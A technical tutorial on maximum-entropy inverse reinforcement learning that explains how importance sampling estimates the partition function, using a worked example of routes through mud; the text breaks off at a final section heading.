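# Inverse reinforcement learning with sampled trajectories and importance weighting

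## Inferring a reward from whole demonstrated trajectories

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring, from observed behaviour, a reward function that would account for it. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer specifies the reward, a number that scores each step an agent takes, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that maximises the total. The inverse problem arises when people can demonstrate a task more easily than they can score it. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) uses highway driving as its example. A driver balances following distance, speed, distance from the kerb and perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane. Abbeel and Ng were competent drivers, but they did not believe they could confidently specify how much weight to give each.

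The problem is part of imitation learning, the study of how machines can learn from demonstrations. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) divides the field into behavioural cloning, which reproduces the demonstrated behaviour directly, and inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer the objective behind it. Control engineers call inverse reinforcement learning "inverse optimal control", a name that Osa and colleagues trace to work by Kalman in 1964.

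### States, actions and trajectories

The usual setting is a Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in a state s, such as a position on a map or the joint angles of a robot arm, and chooses an action a. The dynamics, which may be random, then determine the next state. A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state. Running a policy for one episode produces a trajectory τ, the full sequence of states and actions. A demonstration is a trajectory that the expert produced.

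Roboticists often work with cost, which is negative reward, c = -r, so that a good trajectory has a low cost. A learned cost function with adjustable parameters θ assigns a cost to each step, and the cost of a trajectory is the sum over its steps:

c_θ(τ) = Σ_t c_θ(s_t, a_t)

(Some formulations shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The plain sum corresponds to γ = 1.)

Suppose an agent has to cross a field by one of four routes, A, B, C or D, which cross 0, 1, 2 and 3 muddy cells and are otherwise identical. The reward for a route is −θ times its number of muddy cells, where θ, the only unknown, measures how much the expert dislikes mud. Of ten demonstrations, eight follow route A, one follows B and one follows C, for an average of 0.3 muddy cells.

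### Why behaviour alone does not fix the reward

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterised the set of all reward functions under which a given policy is optimal. This set always contains more than one function. One of them is the reward that is zero everywhere, under which every policy is optimal.

Inferring θ from the four routes works badly if we assume the expert never makes mistakes. If all the demonstrations had followed route A, any positive θ would explain them, and we couldn't tell whether the expert disliked mud slightly or strongly. Because the expert sometimes makes mistakes, the actual demonstrations include B and C, which no positive θ makes optimal. The only value that makes all ten demonstrations optimal is θ = 0, which is useless as an estimate.

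Abbeel and Ng avoided part of the difficulty by aiming to match the expert's performance. They described each state by a list of features, assumed that the true reward was a weighted sum of them, and searched for behaviour whose expected feature totals matched the expert's. Matching these totals gives the learner the same expected reward as the expert under any weighting, including the unknown true one. They stated that the method need not recover the expert's reward. In the field example, the only feature is mud, so an agent that matches the expert's average of 0.3 muddy cells does as well as the expert for any θ.

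However, matching the average does not determine the behaviour. An agent could reach an average of 0.3 by taking A 70% of the time and B 30%, or A 90% of the time and D 10%. These behaviours are quite different, and the demonstrations give no reason to favour either.

### The maximum-entropy model

In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) used a principle from statistics to choose among the distributions over trajectories that match the expert's feature totals. They chose the one with the highest entropy. The entropy of a distribution p, H(p) = -Σ p log p, measures how evenly it spreads its probability. They reasoned that any other choice would imply a preference between trajectories that the data do not support. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, mention a second justification from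 game theory. If an adversary may pick the true distribution from those consistent with the data, the maximum-entropy choice minimises the expected log loss.

When the dynamics are deterministic, so that an action always leads to the same next state, the solution has a simple form. In terms of cost it is

p(τ) = exp(-c_θ(τ)) / Z, where Z = Σ_τ exp(-c_θ(τ))

and the sum runs over every feasible trajectory, meaning every trajectory that the dynamics allow. Z is the partition function. It makes the probabilities add to one, and in continuous spaces it is an integral instead of a sum. (Random dynamics need extra care, because the formula can then reward gambling on lucky outcomes.)

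Under this model, two trajectories of equal cost are equally likely, and each additional unit of cost multiplies the probability by exp(-1), or about 0.37. The lowest-cost trajectory is the most probable, but every feasible trajectory has nonzero probability, so an expert's mistake is unlikely but still consistent with the model. *Hyperbolic Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adopts the model because it tolerates imperfect experts.

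An agent whose policy maximises expected reward plus the entropy of its action choices produces trajectories with exactly these probabilities. Such an agent prefers good actions but also gains a little from varying them. Gleave and Toyer point out that the entropy bonus in effect treats an expert's suboptimal actions as random mistakes. The reward that the method infers depends on the assumption that people's mistakes follow this exponential pattern.

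For the four routes at θ = 1, the terms exp(-c) are 1, 0.368, 0.135 and 0.050, so Z = 1.553. Dividing by Z gives probabilities of 0.644, 0.237, 0.087 and 0.032, and the expected number of muddy cells is 0.507. This is higher than the expert's average of 0.3, so the model at θ = 1 describes someone more willing to get muddy than the expert was.

### Fitting the cost by maximum likelihood

To find a better θ, one looks for the value that makes the demonstrations most probable. The probability of N independent demonstrations is the product of the N terms exp(-c_θ(τ_i))/Z. Taking the logarithm, dividing by N and reversing the sign gives the loss to minimise, the average negative log-likelihood:

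L(θ) = (1/N) Σ_i c_θ(τ_i) + log Z

The first term is the mean cost of the demonstrations. Minimizing it alone would not work, because lowering the cost of every trajectory would reduce it without limit. The second term prevents this. Lowering the cost of all trajectories by the same amount raises log Z by that amount, so the loss depends only on differences in cost between trajectories.

The gradient follows in two lines. Since Z is a sum of exponentials,

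d(log Z)/dθ = (1/Z) Σ_τ exp(-c_θ(τ)) × (-dc_θ(τ)/dθ) = -Σ_τ p(τ) dc_θ(τ)/dθ

and therefore

dL/dθ = (mean of dc_θ/dθ over the demonstrations) - (mean of dc_θ/dθ under the model)

Gradient descent moves θ against this difference, lowering the cost of the expert's trajectories and raising the cost of those likely under the current model. The two effects cancel when the means agree. When cost is a weighted sum of features, the derivative of a trajectory's cost with respect to each weight is the total of that feature along the trajectory, so the gradient is the difference between the expert's mean feature totals and the model's. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) still uses the gradient in this form. At the minimum the mean totals match, so the fitted model also satisfies Abbeel and Ng's condition for performing as well as the expert.

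In the example, dc_θ/dθ is the number of muddy cells. At θ = 1 the gradient is 0.3 - 0.507 = -0.207, so descent raises θ. This is the right direction, because the expert dislikes mud more than θ = 1 implies. With a step size of 1, the next three values of θ are 1.207, 1.302 and 1.353, and the sequence settles near 1.43.

| θ | Z | Expected muddy cells | Gradient | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.000 | 1.500 | -1.200 | 1.386 |
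| 1 | 1.553 | 0.507 | -0.207 | 0.740 |
| 1.434 | 1.309 | 0.300 | 0.000 | 0.699 |
| 2 | 1.156 | 0.155 | 0.145 | 0.745 |

The loss is convex, with one minimum, because its second derivative is the variance of the mud count under the model, which cannot be negative. Ziebart and colleagues showed the same for any cost that is linear in its features, provided the dynamics are deterministic. If a neural network replaces the linear cost, the gradient formula still holds, but the loss is no longer convex. Gleave and Toyer note that the original justification is also lost, because there is no longer a fixed list of features to match, but that the approach still appears to work well in practice.

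At the fitted value, the four routes have probabilities of 0.764, 0.182, 0.043 and 0.010, compared with demonstrated shares of 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 and 0. With a single parameter, the model can match only the average mud, and it gives route C, which was demonstrated once, less than half its demonstrated share. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, D(p‖p′) = Σ p log(p/p′), measures how far a distribution p′ is from a reference p and is zero only when they coincide. From the demonstrated shares to the fitted model it is 0.060, down from 0.101 at θ = 1. Minimising this divergence is equivalent to minimising the loss, since the two differ only by the entropy of the demonstrations, which θ does not affect. *Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference* (2025) defines the inference problem directly in the KL form.

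The expert's lapses determine the size of θ here. If all ten demonstrations had followed route A, their average mud would be zero. The model's expected mud is above zero at every finite θ, so the gradient would stay negative and θ would grow without bound. How strongly the expert cares about mud is thus estimated from how often the expert tolerates it, and a small set of flawless demonstrations carries little information about that strength.

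### Whole trajectories or single actions

Behavioural cloning needs no partition function. It treats each demonstrated state-action pair as a separate training example and learns to predict the action from the state. The course notes *Inverse RL* describe how its errors compound when one wrong action leads to a state the expert never visited, where further errors are more likely. Abbeel and Ng's baselines included an extreme case, an agent that repeats the expert's action in any state it has seen the expert visit and acts at random everywhere else. By contrast, a cost function also scores states that no demonstration reached, and a planner can use it to find a way back.

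Scoring whole trajectories also has an advantage over some earlier reward-inference models, which assigned probabilities one action at a time, according to the value of the best continuation after each action. Ziebart and colleagues compared the two approaches on a map with three equally good paths between two points. The first junction separates path 3 from the other two, and a later junction separates paths 1 and 2. The action-by-action model gives path 3 a probability of 50% and the others 25% each, only because of where the junctions lie. On the return journey, the junctions come in a different order and the percentages change. The maximum-entropy model, which scores whole trajectories, gives each path a probability of one third in both directions.

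They then tested the models on GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles. Given the start and end of each of 7,403 withheld trips, the maximum-entropy model's most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the driver's actual route, compared with 77.3% for the action-by-action model and 72.4% for a simple fastest-route rule. Its advantage over the action-by-action model is small on this measure but clearer in the probability each model gave to the drivers' actual routes, with an average log probability of -6.85 against -7.91.

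### Why the partition function is the hard part

The first term of the gradient comes directly from the demonstrations. The second is an average over every trajectory the agent could have taken, and the number of these grows exponentially with length. With four actions available at each of 50 steps, there are about 10^30 possible action sequences.

In small, fully known worlds, dynamic programming avoids enumerating every route. Suppose the four routes come from two forks in a row, the first adding either 0 or 2 muddy cells and the second either 0 or 1. Then Z factors into one sum per fork, and at θ = 1 it is (1 + 0.135) × (1 + 0.368) = 1.553, as before. With ten such forks there would be 1,024 routes, but Z would be the product of only ten two-term sums.

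The general algorithm applies the same idea to any network of states. It assigns the value 1 to the end of the episode and works backwards, computing for each state

Z(s) = Σ_a exp(-c_θ(s, a)) Z(s′)

where s′ is the state to which action a leads. The value at the starting state is the partition function. The share of Z(s) that each action contributes is the probability of that action, and a forward pass with these probabilities yields the expected number of visits to every state, from which the gradient follows. Gleave and Toyer present the backward pass as a softened version of value iteration, the standard planning algorithm: the logarithm of a sum of exponentials takes the place of the maximum over actions.

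Ziebart and colleagues ran their method on a road network of over 300,000 segments, so "small" problems can still be sizeable. But they restricted the sum to a fixed class of reasonably good paths, which saved time and limited the influence of routes that loop. The restriction also changes the meaning of Z, because the model then compares the driver's route only with paths in that class.

Beyond such cases, the recursion breaks down for several reasons. The algorithm must visit every state, and a robot arm with seven joints, each recorded to one of 100 angles, has 10^14 configurations even before accounting for speed. If states and actions are continuous, the sum at each step becomes an integral that usually has no closed form. The recursion also requires the dynamics, because one cannot look up Z(s′) without knowing which s′ follows. *Guided Cost Learning* (Finn, Levine and Abbeel, 2016)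 stresses this obstacle in robotics, where a machine may handle objects whose physical properties nobody has measured. And since Z depends on θ, the whole calculation must be repeated after each update of the cost. Finn and colleagues call the partition function the main computational challenge of the approach, and *Hybrid-AIRL* (2025) still describes it as typically intractable in high-dimensional spaces.

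Researchers have approximated Z in several ways, including local Gaussian approximations around the demonstrations and learned estimates of the value function. Finn and colleagues estimated Z from sampled trajectories. Sampling doesn't require a known model of the dynamics, because a robot can carry out a movement and record the result. But the trajectories come from whatever policy the robot runs, not from the distribution p(τ), so an estimate of Z has to correct for the difference by giving each sample an importance weight.

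## Estimating the partition function with importance weights

Importance sampling is a statistical technique for estimating a total or an average under one distribution from samples that come from another. Applying it to the partition function takes one line of algebra, in which every term is multiplied and divided by q(τ), the probability that the sampling policy gives to the trajectory:

Z = Σ_τ exp(-c_θ(τ)) = Σ_τ q(τ) × exp(-c_θ(τ))/q(τ) = E_q[exp(-c_θ(τ))/q(τ)]

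Here E_q denotes an average over trajectories that the sampling policy produces, and the ratio w(τ) = exp(-c_θ(τ))/q(τ) is the importance weight. Running the policy M times and averaging the weights gives an estimate of Z:

Ẑ = (1/M) Σ_j w(τ_j)

Dividing by q(τ) compensates for uneven sampling. If the policy samples one route ten times as often as another of equal cost, each sample of the first route gets a tenth of the weight of a sample of the second.

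Take the four routes at θ = 1, where Z is 1.553, and suppose that the sampling policy tends towards the muddy ones.

| Route | exp(-c) | q | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.000 | 0.1 | 10.00 |
| B | 0.368 | 0.2 | 1.84 |
| C | 0.135 | 0.3 | 0.45 |
| D | 0.050 | 0.4 | 0.12 |

Over many draws the weights average 1.553, the true value of Z, but over a few draws the average can be far off. If five draws are D, D, C, B and C, the estimate is 0.60. Replacing one D with A raises it to 2.57. Route A makes up 64% of Z, but the policy takes it only one time in ten, so 59% of five-draw batches don't include it. Those batches nearly always underestimate Z, and every batch that includes A overestimates it.

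### The gradient estimate

Fitting the cost requires the gradient of the loss, whose second term is the mean of dc_θ/dθ under the model. The same weights turn this into an average over q, namely E_q[w dc_θ/dθ]/Z. Putting Ẑ in place of Z gives

dL/dθ ≈ (1/N) Σ_i dc_θ(τ_i)/dθ - [Σ_j w_j dc_θ(τ_j)/dθ] / [Σ_j w_j]

where i runs over the N demonstrations and j over the M samples. Statisticians call this estimate self-normalised, because it divides the weights by their own sum. Any constant factor in the weights cancels. The expression is also the exact derivative of the loss with log Ẑ in place of log Z, so a program can compute it by differentiating the sampled loss.

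The batch D, D, C, B, C gives an expected mud of 1.47 cells, and the batch with A gives 0.31, compared with a true value of 0.507. The corresponding gradients are -1.17 and -0.01, while the true gradient is -0.207. Both have the correct sign, but the first would produce a step more than five times too large and the second almost no step.

Unlike Ẑ, the self-normalised estimate is biased. With a single sample, the extreme case, the weight cancels and the estimate is the mud on the sampled route. Its average is then 2.0, the mean under q, whatever the cost function. Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018) note in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* that the bias typically shrinks in proportion to 1/M. The squared bias therefore becomes negligible compared with the variance as M grows, but it can be substantial when M is small.

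Finn and colleagues report that some earlier work suggested dropping the importance weights. If we weight each sample by exp(-c_θ) without dividing by q, the expected mud in the example converges to 0.916 instead of 0.507 as the number of samples grows. Gradient descent would then settle at θ = 2.02, not 1.43, because the fitted cost has to offset the sampling policy's bias towards mud. An agent acting on that cost would cross 0.15 muddy cells on average, half the expert's 0.3. Finn and colleagues tested their method without the weights on a simulated point mass, using 40 demonstrations from known distributions. It recovered roughly the right mean trajectory but significantly overestimated the variance.

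### How unknown dynamics cancel

The weight contains q(τ), and the probability of a trajectory depends on the dynamics as well as the policy:

q(τ) = F(τ) × Π_t π(a_t|s_t)

F(τ) is the probability of the starting state multiplied by the probability of every transition in the trajectory τ. A robot's policy gives the probability of each action it took, but we usually have no formula for F(τ).

With a fixed start and deterministic dynamics, F(τ) equals 1 for every feasible trajectory and q(τ) is simply the product of the action probabilities. For random dynamics, Boularias, Kober and Peters (2011), in *Relative Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used a model that contains the same factor. If p(τ) is proportional to F(τ) exp(-c_θ(τ)), the weight becomes

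w(τ) = F(τ) exp(-c_θ(τ)) / [F(τ) Π_t π(a_t|s_t)] = exp(-c_θ(τ)) / Π_t π(a_t|s_t)

and F(τ) has gone. Transitions already occur in the sample at their natural frequency, so nobody has to calculate how likely they were. (Boularias and colleagues also multiply by the action probabilities of a baseline policy. If the baseline is uniform over a fixed number of actions, this is a constant, and the self-normalised gradient removes it.)

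The cancellation is exact, but the model that allows it can misrepresent behaviour when the dynamics are random. Gleave and Toyer describe an agent that can reach a goal worth 1 by a safe path, or try a shortcut that reaches the goal half the time and otherwise leads to a reward of -100. Without discounting, the three possible trajectories have relative probabilities of exp(1), ½exp(1) and ½exp(-100) under the model with F(τ). The model therefore gives a third of the probability to a successful shortcut and practically none to a failed one. No real agent could behave this way, because the shortcut fails half the time. A cost function fitted with such a model can therefore misrepresent a cautious expert's preferences. Gleave and Toyer consider the trajectory formulation well founded only for deterministic dynamics.

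### Which sampling policies work

The identity for Z fails if q(τ) is zero for a trajectory that contributes to the sum. The lecture notes *Importance Sampling and Variance Reduction Methods* (2016) give the general condition that the sampling density must be positive wherever the target density is positive. Since exp(-c_θ) is positive for any finite cost, the policy must be able to produce every feasible trajectory, which a deterministic policy generally cannot do. If the policy in the field never took route A but kept the other three routes in the same proportions, Ẑ would converge to 0.553, the sum of the remaining terms. The batch D, D, C, B, C gave a similar estimate, 0.60, because five draws can easily miss a route that the policy seldom takes.

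Among the policies that meet this condition, the best for estimating Z makes every weight exp(-c_θ(τ))/q(τ) equal, so the weights have zero variance. This requires q to be proportional to exp(-c_θ). Because q sums to one, the constant of proportionality is 1/Z, and the ideal sampling distribution is the maximum-entropy model itself. In the field, every weight is then 1.553, and a single draw gives Z exactly.

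Writing down the ideal q requires knowing Z, the quantity to be estimated, but the ideal still indicates how to improve q. In the lecture slides *Inverse Reinforcement Learning (Part II)*, Shkurti adds that the ideal q changes whenever a gradient step changes the cost, so a policy that suited the initial cost may be a poor fit for the final one.

When the samples come from the model, the estimate of Z is perfect but the estimate of the gradient is not. The samples have equal weights, so the estimate of expected mud is an ordinary average and still has sampling noise. Its standard error over five draws is 0.35 cells.

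A sampling policy can satisfy the support condition and still be useless. Owen (2018) notes in *Monte Carlo* that importance sampling can make an intractable problem easy but can also give infinite variance. For example, if there is one continuous action a with cost a²/2, the model is a normal distribution with variance 1. If q is normal with the same mean and a variance of one half or less, the mean square of the weights is infinite, because large actions are so rare under q that their squared weights grow at least as fast as their probability falls. It is therefore more dangerous for a sampling policy to be too narrow than too wide.

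### Measuring the quality of a sample

Practitioners usually check the weights by computing the effective sample size:

ESS = (Σ_j w_j)² / Σ_j w_j²

The effective sample size equals M if all the weights are equal and 1 if a single weight accounts for the whole sum. It is 1.6 out of 5 for the batch that includes route A, because A's weight of 10 makes up 78% of the total.

The typical effective sample size (ESS) depends on the mean squared normalised weight, ρ = E_q[w²]/Z². *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) gives the approximation ESS ≈ M/ρ. In the field, ρ is 4.45, so a thousand draws carry about as much information as 224 draws from the model. Sampling the four routes uniformly would lower ρ to 1.92 and more than double the ESS. The quantity ρ - 1 is the chi-squared divergence between the model and q, which the survey *Optimality in importance sampling* (2025) describes as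 arising naturally from the theory.

A high effective sample size doesn't guarantee a good estimate, though. The batch D, D, C, B, C has an effective sample size of 2.3, higher than the batch with A, although it misses the route that contributes most to Z. The formula uses only the weights in the sample, so trajectories that were never sampled don't affect the result. Elvira and colleagues point out that the formula never gives a value below 1, even when the true variance is infinite and the estimate is worthless. They also note that it doesn't depend on the quantity being averaged, although the same samples may work well for one quantity and badly for another.

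The empirical variance of the weights can mislead in a similar way. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, tested it on sequences of 100 coin flips, using fair coins to estimate an average under coins that land heads 70% of the time. The estimated standard error stayed fairly small as the sample grew to a million, but comparison with the known answer showed that it was misleading. They proposed instead averaging the largest weight's share of the total over repeated samples, and trusting the estimate only when this average is small, for instance below 0.01. The largest weight's share is 0.62 and 0.78 in the two batches of routes, so the rule would reject both. The rule can also fail, as in a case they constructed where a single point carries half of the target probability and the share looks small until the sample includes that point.

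### Why long trajectories are hard

The four-route example is a mild test, because the weight of a real trajectory is a product with one factor for every step, and small mismatches multiply. Suppose that at each step the target picks one of two actions with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, independently of earlier steps, while q picks each with probability 0.5. The normalised weight then gains a factor of 1.2 or 0.8 at every step. The mean square of this factor under q is (1.44 + 0.64)/2 = 1.04, so ρ is 1.04 to the power of the number of steps. After 100 steps ρ is about 50, and a sample of a thousand trajectories has an effective size of about 20. After 500 steps ρ is 3.3 × 10^8.

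Chatterjee and Diaconis proved that the variance can greatly overstate the number of samples needed. The number needed is approximately exp(D(p‖q)), where D(p‖q) is the KL divergence, the average of log(p/q) under the target p. A sample much larger than this is very likely to give an accurate estimate of Z, while a much smaller one is very likely to give an estimate that is too low. For the two actions, the divergence is 0.6 log 1.2 + 0.4 log 0.8 = 0.0201 per step.

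| Steps | Mean squared normalised weight | exp(KL divergence) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.04 | 1.02 |
| 100 | 50 | 7.5 |
| 500 | 3.3 × 10^8 | 2.4 × 10^4 |

The two measures differ because they depend on different trajectories. A typical trajectory from the target chooses the first action about 60% of the time. The mean squared weight comes mainly from trajectories that choose it about 69% of the time and have very large weights. These trajectories contribute little to Z, so an estimate can miss nearly all of them and still be accurate. Keeping the expected squared error small, however, requires enough samples to account for them, so *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* treats ρ as the required sample size.

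The KL threshold is also less sharp than it appears in the table. About half of Z comes from trajectories whose normalised weight exceeds exp(D(p‖q)), and a sample of that size has at best an even chance of containing any of them. The log of the sample size must therefore exceed D(p‖q) by a margin that depends on how much log(p/q) varies under the target. At 500 steps its standard deviation is 4.4, so a margin of one standard deviation raises the requirement from 24,000 samples to about two million. At 100 steps the same margin raises it from 7.5 to 55, roughly the number obtained earlier from the variance. Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*, have since found the exact condition. They study estimates of the probability of rare events, but their result applies to Ẑ/Z if the event is taken to be the whole space. The ratio converges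 to 1 if and only if the normalised weight of a trajectory from the target, divided by the sample size, converges to zero. When the fluctuations of log(p/q) have no upper limit, as in the two-action example, the margin must grow faster than those fluctuations.

Under both criteria, the number of samples needed grows exponentially with trajectory length. For small mismatches, the KL exponent is about half the variance exponent, so a given number of samples can handle trajectories roughly twice as long. In the example, a million samples are enough for about 350 steps under the variance criterion and about 690 under the KL criterion with no margin.

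The required sample size does not always grow exponentially with trajectory length. Chatterjee and Diaconis also analysed paths that run from one corner of an n × n grid to the opposite corner, moving only up or right. The target distribution makes all such paths equally likely, while the sampler flips a fair coin at each step until it reaches an edge, after which the remaining moves are forced. These paths have 2n steps, but the required sample size grows only in proportion to the square root of n, because the two distributions differ mainly in where the path first meets the edge. The growth becomes exponential when the sampling policy consistently differs from the model at every step, which is likely for an untrained policy.

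### Why the estimate of log Z is too low

The loss contains log Z, and taking the logarithm of an unbiased estimate introduces a bias. The logarithm is a concave function, so by Jensen's inequality the average of a logarithm is at most the logarithm of the average:

E[log Ẑ] ≤ log E[Ẑ] = log Z

The two batches of routes happen to illustrate this. Their estimates, 0.60 and 2.57, average 1.59, close to the true value of 1.553. But the logarithms of the estimates average 0.22, below log Z, which is 0.44. Over all possible batches of five, log Ẑ averages 0.05. For a single draw it averages -0.72, which is below log Z by the KL divergence D(q‖p). This gap is the basis of a variational bound on log Z.

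For large samples, the shortfall is about (ρ - 1)/(2M), or 0.02 in the field with 100 draws. When ρ is in the hundreds of millions, the approximation is useless at any practical M, and the estimate may be far too low.

The shortfall affects the gradient because it depends on θ, so an optimiser can reduce the sampled loss by making the estimate of Z worse. For example, suppose the batch is D, D, C, B, C and θ increases. The demonstrations average 0.3 muddy cells, so the first term of the loss rises by 0.3 per unit of θ. The cleanest route in the sample is B, with one muddy cell, so log Ẑ eventually falls by 1 per unit. The sampled loss therefore decreases without limit, and θ goes to infinity. With an A in the batch, log Ẑ levels off and the loss has a minimum at θ = 1.03.

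Finn and colleagues saw the same failure with neural-network cost functions. With small batches, the loss often became unbounded unless they added demonstrations to the samples.

### Clipping, per-step weights and mixtures

The simplest way to control large weights is to clip them, replacing any weight w above a cap with the cap itself. With a cap of 5, route A's weight falls from 10 to 5 and the standard deviation of a single weight falls from 2.89 to 1.46. But Ẑ now converges to 1.053 instead of 1.553, and the estimate of expected mud converges to 0.75 instead of 0.507. Clipping reduces the mean squared error of Ẑ when there are fewer than about 25 draws and increases it when there are more. With five draws the error falls from 1.67 to 0.68, and with 100 draws it rises from 0.08 to 0.27. Raising the cap as the sample grows makes the bias disappear in the limit.

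Clipping has another drawback in inverse reinforcement learning. The trajectories with the largest weights have low cost and are rare under q, and early in training they often resemble the expert's. If a program differentiates the clipped loss directly, a clipped trajectory stops contributing to the numerator of the gradient, because its weight no longer changes with θ.

A trajectory's cost is a sum over steps, and the term for step t depends only on what has happened up to then. Per-step weights therefore leave out the random factors of later steps. In the two-action example, the mean squared normalised weight after ten steps is 1.48, compared with 50 for the whole trajectory of 100 steps. The terms for the last steps gain almost nothing, because their weights still include nearly all the factors.

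For the maximum-entropy model, however, the correct per-step weight contains an unknown. With deterministic dynamics it is

w_t = Z(s_{t+1}) × Π_{k≤t} exp(-c_θ(s_k, a_k))/π(a_k|s_k)

where Z(s_{t+1}) is the partition function for the rest of the episode, the same quantity that dynamic programming computes in small worlds. Leaving it out makes the model short-sighted. Suppose two opening moves cost nothing, but one of them commits the agent to three extra units of cost later. The model prefers the other move by a ratio of exp(3), about 20 to 1, while the truncated weights treat the two as equal. A learned estimate of Z(s_{t+1}) can take its place, and the bias then depends on how accurate that estimate is.

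Sampling from a mixture of policies gives an unbiased estimate when all the probabilities are known. One draws trajectories from several policies and divides each trajectory's exp(-c_θ) by the average probability that the policies give it. A weight can then be large only if every policy in the mixture gives little probability to a low-cost trajectory. Suppose half of the draws in the field example come from the original q and half follow the expert's demonstrated shares of 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 and 0. The combined probabilities are 0.45, 0.15, 0.20 and 0.20, and the largest weight drops from 10 to 2.45. The effective sample size rises from 22% of the draws to 75%, and Ẑ still averages 1.553.

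Using the mixture takes more computation because it requires the probability of every sample under every policy, and the estimate becomes biased again if one of those probabilities is a guess. The expert's distribution is usually unknown, so Finn and colleagues approximated it by fitting a Gaussian to the demonstrations. If the expert's probability of taking route A were assumed to be 0.5 instead of 0.8, the probability of A in the mixture would be 0.30 instead of 0.45, and A's contribution to Ẑ would be 1.5 times as large as it should be.

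## Methods that keep the sampling policy fixed

The least demanding way to use these estimates is to collect the samples once, before learning starts, and reuse them. After each update of the cost function, a program only has to recompute the weights, so a robot doesn't have to move again. If the cost function is linear in its features, the sampled loss is convex, like the exact one. How close their minima are depends on the distribution that generated the samples.

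### Relative entropy inverse reinforcement learning

Boularias and colleagues started from a distribution Q over trajectories, which a baseline policy produces in the real environment. They looked for the distribution P that stays as close as possible to Q while roughly matching the expert's features:

minimise Σ_τ P(τ) log(P(τ)/Q(τ)), subject to |Σ_τ P(τ) f_i(τ) - f̂_i| ≤ ε_i for every feature i

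Here f_i(τ) is the total of feature i along a trajectory, f̂_i is its mean over the demonstrations and ε_i is a tolerance. If Q gives every trajectory the same probability and the tolerances are zero, the solution is the maximum-entropy model.

To solve the problem, one attaches a multiplier θ_i to each feature constraint and a multiplier η to the requirement that P sums to one. Setting the derivative with respect to P(τ) to zero gives

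log(P(τ)/Q(τ)) + 1 - θ·f(τ) + η = 0

and therefore

P(τ) = Q(τ) exp(θ·f(τ)) / Z_Q, where Z_Q = Σ_τ Q(τ) exp(θ·f(τ))

The multipliers are the reward weights, so the cost of a trajectory is c_θ(τ) = -θ·f(τ). (In the field example, the feature is minus the number of muddy cells, and θ keeps its earlier meaning.) Substituting P back into the problem leaves the dual, a function of θ alone to maximise:

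g(θ) = θ·f̂ - log Z_Q - Σ_i ε_i |θ_i|

Apart from the baseline in Z_Q, the first two terms are the maximum-likelihood loss with its sign reversed. The third penalises large weights. The function g is concave, but |θ_i| has a kink at zero, so Boularias and colleagues climbed it with a subgradient, which extends the gradient to functions with kinks:

∂g/∂θ_i = f̂_i - Σ_τ P(τ) f_i(τ) - ε_i sign(θ_i)

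Suppose the baseline in the field is uniform and the tolerance is 0.1. The fit then stops at an average of 0.4 muddy cells instead of 0.3, and θ falls from 1.43 to 1.20. Boularias and colleagues bound the difference in expected reward between the expert and the fitted policy by Σ_i ε_i |θ_i|, which is 0.12 here. If the baseline's average were within the tolerance, θ would be zero.

They proposed to set the tolerances with Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on how far a sample mean can stray from the true mean. For n demonstrations and a confidence level δ, this gives

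ε = R × √(-log(1 - δ)/(2n))

where R is the widest possible range of the feature total. With ten demonstrations, a range of 3 and 95% confidence, ε is 1.16 and the fitted θ is only 0.03. A tolerance of 0.1 would require about 1,350 demonstrations. The inequality allows for the worst possible spread, so anyone with a handful of demonstrations would probably have to choose tighter tolerances by hand.

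### The baseline and the sampling policy

The baseline policy doesn't have to be the one that draws the samples. Let U(τ) be the product of the baseline's action probabilities along a trajectory, and π(τ) the same product for the sampling policy. Once the dynamics cancel, the weight of a sample is

w(τ) = [U(τ)/π(τ)] exp(θ·f(τ))

The sampling policy affects only the error of the estimate, provided it can produce every trajectory that the baseline can. The baseline is part of the model, so changing it changes the answer even with unlimited samples. With a uniform baseline, θ is 1.43 whether the samples come from a uniform policy or from the earlier policy that favours muddy routes. With the policy that favours muddy routes as the baseline, θ is 2.02, because turning that policy into the expert's requires a larger penalty on mud. If the baseline takes the routes in the expert's proportions,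 θ is zero.

The earlier fit without importance weights also gave 2.02 because it is the same calculation. When U equals π, the ratio is 1, so unweighted samples give a consistent estimate for a model whose baseline is the sampling policy. Dropping the weights therefore fits this model instead of the maximum-entropy one, and the fitted θ reproduces the expert's 0.3 muddy cells only when combined with that baseline.

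In *Model-Free IRL Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, Jain, Doshi and Banerjee (2019) tested relative entropy inverse reinforcement learning on a 5 × 5 grid, where an expert walked to the nearest corner while avoiding blue cells. With baseline trajectories from a random policy, the method gave blue a weight of -3.10, because the random walks entered blue cells and the expert did not. Their own new method, which uses no baseline trajectories, gave blue a weight of about zero, or a large positive weight when moves sometimes slipped sideways. Yet its policy made the expert's trajectories more probable than relative entropy's policy did, with or without slipping, so a better fit to the demonstrations did not mean a more accurate reward.

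Their other test used recordings of freeway traffic. From 260 recordings, they selected 12 in which a driver accelerated often near a merging vehicle, and they drew the baseline at random from the full set. Relative entropy inverse reinforcement learning gave a weight of 15.9 to getting ahead of merging trucks and less than 0.1 to each of the other two features, safety and travel time. None of the three other methods gave the truck feature a weight above 0.5, and Jain and colleagues concluded that the recordings contained too little evidence of that preference. But because the baseline came from other drivers, a weight measures how the selected driving differs from ordinary traffic. A manoeuvre that is rare in the baseline sample can therefore receive a large weight from only a few examples.

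### Racetrack, gridworld and ball-in-a-cup

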